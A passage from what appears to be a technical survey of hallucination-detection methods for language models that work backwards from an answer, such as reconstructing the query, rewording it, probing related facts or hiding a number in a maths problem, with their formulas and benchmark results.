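The gap is much smaller in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) wrote direct and reverse questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for what the source text mentions second, and a reverse question asks for what it mentions first. They also tested whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing words. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, with its reasoning switched off.

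GPT-5 still retained some information about the other reversed facts. In multiple-choice tests, where the right answer appears among three wrong ones, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. The models could recognise answers that they failed to produce themselves. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall rather than a missing connection.

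A match test will tend to flag correct answers about little-known subjects as invented, and users have the fewest other ways to check those answers. On PHD, true passages about obscure subjects failed most often. Results for Gemini 3 Pro fit this pattern. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

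These findings suggest several changes to the backward step, the easiest of which is to let the backward model reason before it answers. Reasoning improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The model would still fail to recall about 7% of the stored facts on reverse questions, compared with 26% without reasoning.

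A program could also show the backward model the original query among several similar ones and ask which one the response answers, instead of asking it to write a query. The similar queries are essential because a model that sees only the original may just agree with it, as ChatGPT did when it accepted every passage in PHD. The options must also include the query that a false response actually answers, or the model may pick the original because no other option fits better.

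Developers who train their own backward model can also train it on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed facts than ordinary models with the same computing budget. The reverse-trained model of Yerram and colleagues goes further and reads only backwards.

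The reversal curse doesn't apply to facts in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that a model given "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer that B is A. If a user supplies a document with the question, the backward step can use that document too, so it no longer has to rely on what the model learned in training.

### Asking again about the same image

Questions about medical images have this advantage because the model has the image as evidence both when it answers and when it checks the answer. *V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) describes a four-step backward check for such questions.

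1. The model answers a question about an image, and the program records how much attention it paid to each part of the image.
2. A second model picks out one key term from the question and one from the answer, and writes a new question that gives the answer's term and asks for the question's. If the model located a pneumothorax (air around the lung) in the "left upper lung", the new question is what abnormality the left upper lung shows.
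3. The first model answers the new question about the same image. The program adds 0.7 times the attention pattern from the first step to the model's own, so that it looks at roughly the same places again.
4. The second model compares the new answer with the expected one, here "pneumothorax". Anything short of full agreement counts as a sign of hallucination.

Some questions can't be reversed. If the question asks what type of scan this is and the answer is "CT", there is no second term to ask for. In such cases, V-Loop only rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays the same, which is a forward check.

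Jin, Liao and Xia tested V-Loop with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of medical questions. On open-ended questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and it beat the competing methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Including yes/no questions, which usually lack a second term, reduced its scores. In the worst case, its AUROC with Lingshu-7B fell from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

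The main comparison favored V-Loop by giving semantic entropy only two samples per question, so semantic entropy could only record whether the two agreed. It also left out a stronger variant, VASE, because VASE takes more computation. On one of the three question sets, VASE scored 0.709 with the model MedGemma, against 0.660 for V-Loop, while V-Loop was slightly ahead with the other two models. Combining VASE and V-Loop gave scores of 0.735 to 0.781, better than either alone, so the backward question seems to catch errors that sampling misses.

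V-Loop also needs a competent model. It scored much lower with LLaVA-Med, an older model that often misread the images, because LLaVA-Med hallucinated on the second question too.

### Errors that survive the round trip

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *PROVE* that an image doesn't help V-Loop and similar methods if the model misreads it the same way twice. In their example, models were shown a brain scan and asked which hemisphere was abnormal. By convention, a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's left is on the right of the image. The lesion was on the patient's left, but three of four leading models answered "right".

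More samples would only repeat the answer. A reversed question about the right hemisphere would probably fail as well, because the model would attend to the right of the image and find the lesion there. V-Loop's reuse of attention can't correct this either, since the model attended to the correct spot and only mislabeled it. Zhou and colleagues argue that checks like these tend to reinforce errors that come from a systematic misreading.

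The argument is convincing, but they didn't measure how often it applies. They did not include V-Loop among the five methods they ran for comparison, and they say left/right errors are rare.

To separate the evidence from the question, one part of their detector asks a model to describe what the image shows without mentioning the answer or the terms of the question, then checks whether the description supports the answer. A description that places the lesion on the right side of the picture can expose the mistake if the checker knows the convention. Without this part, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.797.

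Using a different model to check the answers can also help, as it did for InterrogateLLM. When each of the four models checked its own answers, PROVE's AUROC over all the answers together was 0.726. It rose to 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked them all. For answers by Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 0.648 to 0.844.

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models tend to miss their own errors. But GPT-5.4 gave the highest AUROC for every model's answers, including its own (0.801). No other model scored above 0.735 when checking the answers of all four. A checker's strength may therefore matter more than its independence, and someone who already uses the strongest model may gain little by having a weaker one check its answers.

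Some shared errors will go undetected whichever models are combined. ChatGPT wrote in its article on the National Hockey League that the league had 31 teams, which was true until another joined in 2021. Reverse Validation passed the article because the league could still be identified from the description. Yang and colleagues point out that a model is confident about outdated facts, and other models trained on text from the same period would be too. A check needs a current source to catch such errors.

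### Short answers and mostly true ones

Answers that fit many queries, which are usually short, and answers with one false detail call for opposite remedies. InterrogateLLM's results show signs of trouble with short answers. Few films share a cast, but an author may publish two books in the same year, and the AUROC was lower on books than on films for all three models. (The models may also have known less about the books.)

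The obvious remedy is to ask for a longer answer. If a model also has to give a book's publisher and topic, its response will fit fewer titles. Reverse Validation works this way, since it uses everything a passage says about its subject.

Each true detail, however, makes a false one easier to overlook, such as one invented name in a film's full cast. The benchmark for InterrogateLLM hardly tests this. Under its 80% rule, an answer that adds one invented name to a complete cast of four or more counts as correct, so missing that name did not lower a detector's score. The method may therefore be worse at finding single false details than its scores suggest.

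Reverse Validation is at least somewhat sensitive to invented facts. Yang and colleagues ran it on 200 biographical passages written by GPT-3, all of which contained errors. The method's two versions caught 74.2% and 67.2% of the passages, including some in which only one sentence in ten was false. The rule that a name must meet more than 90% of the requirements should help, because one false claim out of ten is enough to fail. However, the test included no fully correct passages, so it couldn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

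Splitting the response into single claims would expose a false detail more reliably, but it brings back the first problem, because the name "Humphrey Bogart" alone points to dozens of films. A compromise is to keep part of the original query in the backward question and accept a list as the answer. If a supposed cast of *Casablanca* included Mary Astor, the backward question could be which films Astor made in 1942. *Casablanca* wouldn't be among them, and a true name wouldn't be flagged just because the actor had made other films that year. This takes one question per name, and each question can still fail because of the reversal curse.

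### Results on newer models

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful recent test of InterrogateLLM in *CHORD*, as a baseline for their own detector. They adapted its prompts and tested it on eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Ministral 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The seven sets of tasks went well beyond film casts and included factual questions, school mathematics, programming and using software tools.

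InterrogateLLM's average AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.74 for every model. That was the best of the six methods that need no training, but semantic entropy was never more than about 0.02 behind. Asking the models how confident they were gave only 0.52 to 0.55. CHORD reached 0.79 to 0.83, but it learns from labelled answers by other models and has to read a model's internal activations. InterrogateLLM needs only text, so unlike CHORD it can check a model that is available only through a company's interface.

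These averages are lower than most of the original results on films, but they cover harder and more varied tasks, so they don't show that the method works less well on newer models. They do show that it isn't limited to questions with a fixed pattern. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.73, only slightly below the average, even though a model that has learned a misconception might be expected to reproduce it both when answering and when rebuilding the query.

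Deng and colleagues count an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, which puts any backward check at a disadvantage. The check will usually flag that reply because it fits every question. A practical system should recognise such replies and let them through before it runs the check.

Later comparisons may also leave out the method's most useful feature, the use of other models to rebuild the query. *AURORA* (2026) tests InterrogateLLM with a single model that both answers the query and rebuilds it, so that the method has no more resources than the detector under study. That makes the comparison fair, but the largest gains on Llama-2's responses came from adding other models, and a developer with access to several has no reason to use only one.

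## How are alternative queries with the same answer used?

A match test depends on reconstructing the right query, which is difficult when a response fits several. Some methods therefore compare a set of queries. They usually start from the user's query, create other versions of it or related questions, and check how the model's answers change. One of them, inverse entropy, also works backwards by estimating which version of the query each answer came from, without needing a model to reconstruct the query.

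### How inverse entropy works

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a good model should give similar answers to queries with the same meaning. Its method has seven steps.

1. A program makes nine new versions of the query, for example by having ChatGPT paraphrase it. With the original, that makes ten.
2. The model answers each version five times.
3. The program picks one of the five answers to each version at random. Call the queries x₀ to x₉ and the chosen answers y₀ to y₉.
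4. It measures the similarity, a, of every pair of queries and every pair of answers. It then divides each similarity by the total for its row, which gives a table of probabilities for the queries, U[i,j] = a(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σₖ a(xᵢ, xₖ), and a table V for the answers, computed in the same way.
5. It combines the tables to estimate how likely each query is, given each answer: P(xᵢ|yⱼ) = Σₖ V[j,k] · U[k,i].
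6. It computes the score, H(X|Y) = −Σ P(xᵢ|yᵢ) log P(xᵢ|yᵢ).
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 thirty times and averages the scores. A high average means that the model is uncertain.

Step 5 describes a short random walk that starts at one answer, moves to a similar answer, then to the query that produced it, and finally to a similar query. A query therefore gets a high probability if queries like it produced answers like the starting one.

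### An example with three versions

Suppose three versions of the query about Australia's capital have a pairwise similarity of 0.5, which is low for paraphrases but keeps the arithmetic simple. Identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0. Each row of U then has 1/2 for the query itself and 1/4 for each of the other two.

If all three answers are "Canberra", every entry in V is 1/3 because each answer is equally likely to have come from any version, and the score is −3 · (1/3) · log(1/3) = 1.10. If the third version gets "Sydney" instead, the first two probabilities are (1/2 · 1/2) + (1/2 · 1/4) = 0.375 and the third is 0.5, which gives 1.08. With three different answers, all three probabilities are 0.5 and the score is 1.04.

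The score should rise when the answers disagree, but here it falls because −p log p increases only until p reaches about 0.37, and with three versions p already starts at 0.33. With ten versions, p starts at 0.1 and the score rises as it should.

| Answers | Score with three versions | Score with ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| One different | 1.08 | 2.39 |
| All different | 1.04 | 3.10 |

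Inv-Entropy includes only the probability that each answer came from its own query, while the usual conditional entropy includes every combination of query and answer. If every version of a query gets the answer "Canberra", the answer gives no clue to which version the user entered. That ambiguity causes trouble in a match test, but among paraphrases it is a good sign. With ten versions, the usual entropy would then be at its maximum of 2.30, and it would fall only slightly, to 2.27, if the answers were all different. With enough versions, a high Inv-Entropy score means that the wording affected the answers.

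Song and colleagues use a result about numerical functions to justify changing the query. Let f be the true function and g a model's approximation of it. If an input is changed randomly by small amounts of size σ, in directions that leave f the same, the variance of g divided by σ² is approximately ‖∇g‖² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients of f and g. A large variance shows that the model reacts to changes that shouldn't matter. A small variance doesn't show that the model is right, because if g is always f + 5, the two gradients are identical and the variance is close to zero, but every answer is wrong.

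### How well inverse entropy detects errors

Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old, on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions have short factual answers, MMLU is multiple choice, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table compares the AUROC of Inv-Entropy with that of semantic entropy and the best of seven rival methods.

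| Question set | GPT-3.5: Inv-Entropy | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Llama: Inv-Entropy | Semantic entropy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.740 | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.637 |
| MMLU | 0.780 | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
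| GSM8K | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.582 | 0.511 | 0.548 |

Inv-Entropy came first in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of its leads over the next-best method are no larger than the standard deviations, which are around 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and often higher for Llama. Its lead is clearly larger than that only on MMLU with GPT-3.5.

The temperature also favoured Inv-Entropy on TriviaQA. The rival methods' scores for GPT-3.5 come from a temperature of 0.3, where methods that only resample answers have little variation to measure. At 1.4, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.579 to 0.732, and the score for LUQ rose from 0.637 to 0.817, slightly above the 0.810 that Inv-Entropy reached with a smaller embedding model.

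The backward direction seems to help. When Song and colleagues instead used the forward probabilities P(yᵢ|xᵢ) from the same tables, GPT-3.5's AUROC barely changed on TriviaQA but fell by 0.03 to 0.07 on the other four datasets. Using one answer per version instead of five lowered the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU, but by less than 0.05 elsewhere. Results also depend on the language model used to measure similarity. Across three such models, the AUROC on MMLU ranged from 0.634 to 0.780. Song and colleagues call the differences modest overall, but the one on MMLU is larger than the method's lead over its best rival.

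### Rewording the question

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) directly compare the answers to different versions of a question. They asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no, giving 7 and 13 as factors. Two more samples also answered no, although one gave the factors as 7 and 19. A check that only resamples the answer would find that all three agree and miss the error.

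The same model answered correctly when the researchers reworded the question. It said yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", whether the number's only factors are 3691 and one, and whether only 1 and 3691 divide it. All three answers contradict the original answer, so the check flags the original answer.

SAC3 works in three stages.

1. A model writes ten rewordings of the query, then checks each against the original and discards any that change the meaning.
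2. The model under test answers each rewording. A second model, the verifier, can also answer the original query and the rewordings.
3. A model compares each new question and answer with the original pair, and gives 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't. The average is the score.

The third stage has to compare whole question-answer pairs because rewording a question can reverse its answer. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

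The full score is Z = Z₁ + λ(Z₂ + Z₃), where Z₁ is the original model's average on the rewordings, Z₂ is the verifier's average on the original query, and Z₃ is the verifier's average on the rewordings. The weight λ, which is 1 by default, reflects how much to trust the verifier.

On 500 questions about prime numbers, half with a false answer attached, rewording gave an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.659 for resampling. On 500 questions about whether a US state had a senator from a particular college, the figures were 0.997 and 0.561. These results are less impressive than they look, because every number was prime and the correct answer to every senator question was no. If rewording only made the model more likely to call any number prime, it would score just as well on this test but would flag correct answers about numbers that aren't prime.

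Two sets of open questions gave a more realistic test. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the AUROC was 0.742 for resampling and 0.813 for rewording. It rose to 0.880 when the verifier Guanaco-33B, instead of GPT-3.5, answered the rewordings. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.705 for resampling and 0.772 for rewording, but only 0.727 for the verifier alone. A second model therefore helps on questions that it can answer well, as Zhang and colleagues also found when they varied λ.

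### Errors that survive rewording

Later work suggests that rewording questions exposes many errors but misses a large minority. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried ten rewordings, along with different instructions and sampling settings. At least one combination produced the right answer for 62% of the questions. For 36%, the model never answered correctly or expressed uncertainty, and for the other 2% it expressed uncertainty at least once but never answered correctly.

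The 36% isn't a miss rate for SAC3, because SAC3 looks for disagreement and still flags a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. But disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. Among the errors that rewording could correct, the median share of rewordings that did so was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so taking the most common answer usually wouldn't have helped.

Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced the share of questions that the model got confidently wrong every time from 36% to 4%, because it now expressed uncertainty at least once on most of them. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the errors that remained.

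How consistently a model answers also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* reports that most errors about the misconceptions in TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many models chose a different answer to more than half of the questions when only the order of the options changed. The paper also shows that overall accuracy hides these changes. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on every version of Med-HALT but changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions.

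A second model can catch errors that the first repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that the share of cases that are hard to detect from agreement ranged from 16% to 77% across models, and that the same prompt was often hard with one model but not with another. This is a good reason to use a second model as a verifier, but models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, although it compared them on only 46 questions. A verifier as good as the original model may therefore be less independent than SAC3's results with much weaker verifiers suggest.

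### Facts that belong together

Neighbourhood consistency replaces rewordings with questions about related facts. Someone who really knows that Canberra is Australia's capital should also know that the federal parliament meets there. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use three kinds of neighbouring fact: prerequisites, logical implications and facts on the same theme. Their score is

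S = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always gets the main question right, and gets three neighbouring ones right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The score is (0.9 · 0.8 · 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.42, well below the ordinary average of 0.6. A single neighbouring question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

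Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the neighbours, which then went through several checks, including one by experts. In a pilot test, the researchers took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context to the prompt. In one case, other speakers all named the wrong person as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so perfect agreement between samples didn't show that an answer would withstand misleading context.

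Among these consistently answered facts, the main tests compared the 35% that had the highest neighbourhood scores with the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percent, when the prompt included a misleading discussion among peers or a misleading source.

| Model | Peers: high score | Peers: low score | Source: high score | Source: low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
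| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Facts with well-known neighbours were clearly more stable, but the misleading context still changed some of those answers. The gap did not consistently narrow in larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters. Prompting a model to reconsider its answer helped more reliably than having it reason step by step first. For the low-scoring facts in Qwen3-30B, reconsidering reduced the loss under peer pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%.

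The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B to give the same answer to a new question with and without surrounding text, some of it about neighbouring facts. On 100 newly learned facts, it averaged 60.6% accuracy when the context was misleading, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods.

Computing the score requires the correct answers, so it can't check a response whose truth is unknown. The main tests also included only facts that the models answered correctly, so they show which true answers are fragile, not which answers are false. A detector could use the same idea by looking for contradictions, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. If a model says that Sydney is Australia's capital but also that the country's parliament meets in Canberra, one of the answers is probably wrong.

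### What each method measures

Inv-Entropy and SAC3 both respond to changes in wording, but Inv-Entropy scores the query and SAC3 scores a particular response. Suppose a user's query gets the answer "Sydney" and nine rewordings all get "Canberra". SAC3 gives the response the maximum score of 1, because all nine answers differ from it. If the user gets "Canberra" and only one of the nine rewordings gets "Sydney", the score is 1/9. With the similarities from the earlier example, Inv-Entropy gives 2.39 in both cases, so it can flag a risky question but can't show whether the user's answer is the one that differs from the rest.

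If the model answers "Sydney" to every version of the question, Inv-Entropy finds no problem, and SAC3 can find one only through the verifier. Questions about related facts might still expose the error, unless the rest of the model's knowledge is consistent with it. They wouldn't help with knowledge that is consistent but outdated, such as the hockey league having 31 teams.

Checking an answer with neighbouring questions can flag true answers as false. A model may know one fact about an obscure person and nothing else, so it can answer the original question correctly and the neighbouring ones badly. Many neighbouring questions also start from the answer, and a model that learned a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other (the reversal curse). Rewording the original question avoids the reversal problem because every version asks for the fact in the same direction.

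### Choosing the alternatives

SAC3 works best with rewordings that have exactly the same meaning as the original, but these are the least suitable for Inv-Entropy. If the program gives every pair of queries a similarity of 1, all entries in U are equal, and so are all the values of P(xᵢ|yⱼ). With ten versions, the score is then 2.30 whatever the model answers. Inv-Entropy works only if the versions differ somewhat in meaning, or at least the similarity measure scores them as different.

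This may partly explain why Song and colleagues got better results with GAAP, their own way of generating versions. GAAP replaces important words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, or deletes them. It then splices the resulting sentences together and repeats the process. GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three question sets in that comparison, with both models.

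GAAP can also change the question's meaning. In one example, the question is which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982, and some versions replace "golfer" with "driver" or "medalist". A model that answers these versions differently isn't necessarily uncertain about the original. Inv-Entropy compensates by giving less weight to links between dissimilar queries, whereas SAC3 discards any rewording that fails its check and counts the rest equally.

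Other methods change more than the query's wording. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SPUQ, which also varies the temperature, inserts extra tokens and rewrites the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model). These changes test whether an answer depends on irrelevant details, but they don't supply a competing question.

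None of these methods deliberately searches for a different question that fits the response better, such as "What is Australia's largest city?" for the answer "Sydney". The backward step could supply such questions, since InterrogateLLM already reconstructs several queries for each response. Comparing how well the response fits each query would require the model's token probabilities or many samples.

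## Does the check work on step-by-step reasoning?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the backward step more information for inferring the question. "Sydney" alone could answer many questions, but a page of reasoning that ends in "Sydney" usually shows which question the model was answering. In mathematics, if the backward step has to recover a number from the problem, a program can also check the result exactly.

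### Answering a different question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model answers without enough knowledge, it is answering a question the user didn't ask. In their account, the model first interprets the user's query, then answers its own interpretation. Five kinds of query can lead to this: those that have no known answer, leave out necessary facts, have an unclear aim, contain a false premise, or ask for an opinion.

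Suppose a user asks which city replaced Canberra as Australia's capital. No city has, but a model might reason that Melbourne was the seat of government until 1927 and answer "Melbourne". That would be the right answer if the user had asked which city Canberra replaced. A backward step that infers the question from the reasoning alone will probably produce that question instead of the user's, and the mismatch reveals the error.

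Their method, trace inversion, has three steps.

1. The model answers the query and writes out its reasoning, called a trace.
2. The same model receives only the trace, with an instruction to reconstruct the original question and not to answer it.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed query with the real one. If at least two find a mismatch, the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the answer.

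One check measures how similar the embeddings of the original and reconstructed queries are. Another prompts the model to judge whether the two queries share the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a model built to detect risky output, to judge whether the original query supports the reconstructed one. InterrogateLLM makes a similar comparison, but it reconstructs the query from the answer alone.

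Small differences between the original and reconstructed questions can matter. In one test question, a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. It should abstain because the text doesn't include the answer. But gpt-oss-120b reconstructed, from its own reasoning, a question about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites an answer based on a stereotype. The two questions' embeddings were too similar to reveal the change, but Granite Guardian detected it.

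Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models with up to 120 billion parameters on nine datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and social bias. They counted a decision as correct if the system abstained when the model would have been wrong, or answered when the model was right. Trace inversion made the correct decision 73.2% of the time on average. Abstaining when the model's token probabilities were low scored 55.8%, and relying on the model's stated confidence scored 54.3%. The best of the five rival methods, which checks whether the model changes its answer when given an argument for a different one, scored 57.6%. Trace inversion came first in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

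The competing methods were surprisingly weak, however, since tossing a coin would score 50%. With the model phi-4 on one reading test, the token-probability method scored 30.3%. Reversing its decisions would have scored 69.7%, slightly more than trace inversion's 69.4%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold that minimised errors on a separate set of questions. A well-chosen threshold shouldn't score far below 50%, because at least one of always abstaining and never abstaining scores 50% or more. Part of trace inversion's lead over confidence-based methods may therefore come from thresholds that didn't suit the test questions.

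The results on unanswerable questions are more convincing. On datasets that included them, the competing methods scored 14 to 20 points lower on average than on other datasets in the same domain, while trace inversion scored only 3 to 7 points lower. This fits the theory, because a model has to change an unanswerable question before answering it.

The theory fits ordinary mistakes less well. A model that adds 17 and 25 and gets 43 has answered the right question incorrectly, so the question can still be inferred from its reasoning. The query can also be inferred from any reasoning that begins by restating it, regardless of what follows. To catch an arithmetic error, a check has to examine the numbers.

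### Hiding a number in the problem

Two early methods, Self-Verification and FOBAR, have a model solve a problem several times, then test each candidate answer by hiding a number in the problem and asking the model to recover it using that answer. The model should recover the number more often from a right answer than from a wrong one.

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates FOBAR with a problem that asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. Of 40 sampled solutions, 24 gave the answer 23 and 16 gave 21. A majority vote would choose 23, but the correct answer is 21, because the three numbers are 21, 23 and 25.

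FOBAR replaces 69 with x, and the model has to find x given that the answer is 21. In all ten attempts, the model added 21, 23 and 25 and got 69, which matches the hidden number. When the researchers gave it 23 as the answer instead, it added 23, 25 and 27 in all ten attempts and got 75, which doesn't match.

The forward score of a candidate c, F(c), is its share of the votes. The backward score is its share of the successful recoveries:

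B(c) = (Z(c) + ε) / Σ (Z(c′) + ε)

Here Z(c) is the number of successes for candidate c, counted over every number that the program hides, and the sum runs over all candidates c′. The tiny constant ε, 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The combined score is proportional to

F(c)^α · B(c)^(1−α)

with α = 0.5, which gives the two directions equal weight. For 21 this is √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63, and for 23 it is √(0.6 × 10⁻⁹) = 0.00002, so FOBAR chooses 21.

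The answer 21 could also win with a less clear backward result. It has 16 votes and 23 has 24, so 21 wins if it has more than one and a half times as many backward successes as 23. If the model never recovers the hidden number from either candidate, the backward scores are equal and 23 wins by majority vote.

Self-Verification, a slightly older method, comes from *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). The model rewrites the question and candidate answer as a statement, such as "The smallest of the three numbers is 21", and then looks for the hidden number. The method selects the candidate that most often leads the model to the correct hidden number, regardless of forward votes. For questions without suitable numbers, the model only judges whether the statement is consistent with the rest of the problem.

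### How much the hidden number helped

Self-Verification raised a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.8% with a single solution to 65.1%. When Weng and colleagues used Self-Verification to choose between the two most popular answers from many samples, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. In later tests by Jiang and colleagues, Self-Verification was less accurate on average than a simple majority vote for each of the three models.

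FOBAR did better than the vote. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. All three models are now obsolete.

| Model | One solution | Majority vote | Backward score only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.6 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

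The gain over the majority vote shrank from 2.1 points with the weakest model to 0.3 with the strongest. One reason for the small gains is that FOBAR can only choose among the sampled answers, so it fails when none of them is right. In a separate run with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the majority vote failed on 505 problems, and 211 of these had no right answer among the samples. FOBAR still failed on 240 of the other 294.

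Jiang and colleagues also found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from right candidate answers as from wrong ones. This difference is far smaller than in the example with odd numbers, partly because models often fail to recover the number even from the right answer.

### When the reverse problem is harder

Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) measured this difficulty in *Fill in the Blank*. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of GSM8K problems in their usual form, but only 38.6% when it was given the right answer and had to fill in a number missing from the problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 58.4% to 10.8%.

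Much of the difficulty came from how the problems were worded. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1% when it first restated the problem to ask for an unknown x, and to 48.7% when it also wrote a program that passed equations to a solver. Deb and colleagues then combined several methods and tested each proposed number by solving the original problem with it, which raised accuracy to about 65%.

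Newer models don't always do worse in the reverse direction. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on original and reversed versions of six problem sets. On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 did worse in reverse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.5%. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, 14 of the 20 did better in reverse, and Gemma 3 12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4%.

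Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of AIME problems explain part of these gains. Some problems are also easier to work backwards. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 is harder than multiplying those factors, 83 and 97, to recover the number.

Reversal is probably harder for FOBAR than their results suggest. They kept a reversed problem only if Gemini 3 Flash could recover the hidden number, which removed ambiguous problems and probably some of the hardest ones. FOBAR hides every number in turn and has no such filter.

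FOBAR's wording may also cause errors. Models sometimes answered the original problem instead of the reversed one. This happened in 1.4% of cases when Zhao and colleagues rewrote the GSM8K problems to ask naturally for the hidden number. It happened in 5.7% when they kept the original question and added a second one, much as FOBAR does.

### When the hidden number can't settle the matter

Several values can fit the same answer. If a shop packs 50 eggs in boxes of six, it needs nine boxes, but it would also need nine for any number of eggs from 49 to 54. A model asked to recover the 50 might reasonably say 54, and FOBAR would count this as a failure because it accepts only an exact match.

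Other numbers have no effect on the answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and worked 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The question is how much she earned at the weekend. The answer, $169, contains no information about Friday, so nobody can recover the 9 from it. Jiang and colleagues expect such numbers to do little harm, since the model probably won't recover them from any candidate.

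That is true only if the model reads the problem correctly. Suppose it counts Friday as part of the weekend and gets $286. If it makes the same mistake when it works backwards, it can recover all four numbers from the wrong answer and none from the right one.

| What the model counts as the weekend | Numbers recovered from $169 (right) | Numbers recovered from $286 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
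| Friday to Sunday | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The backward step is good at catching arithmetic slips, because the model is unlikely to repeat them in reverse. It is much worse at catching a misreading, which affects both the forward and backward steps. Using a different model for the backward step could help, as it did for InterrogateLLM.

### Checking the answer against the whole problem

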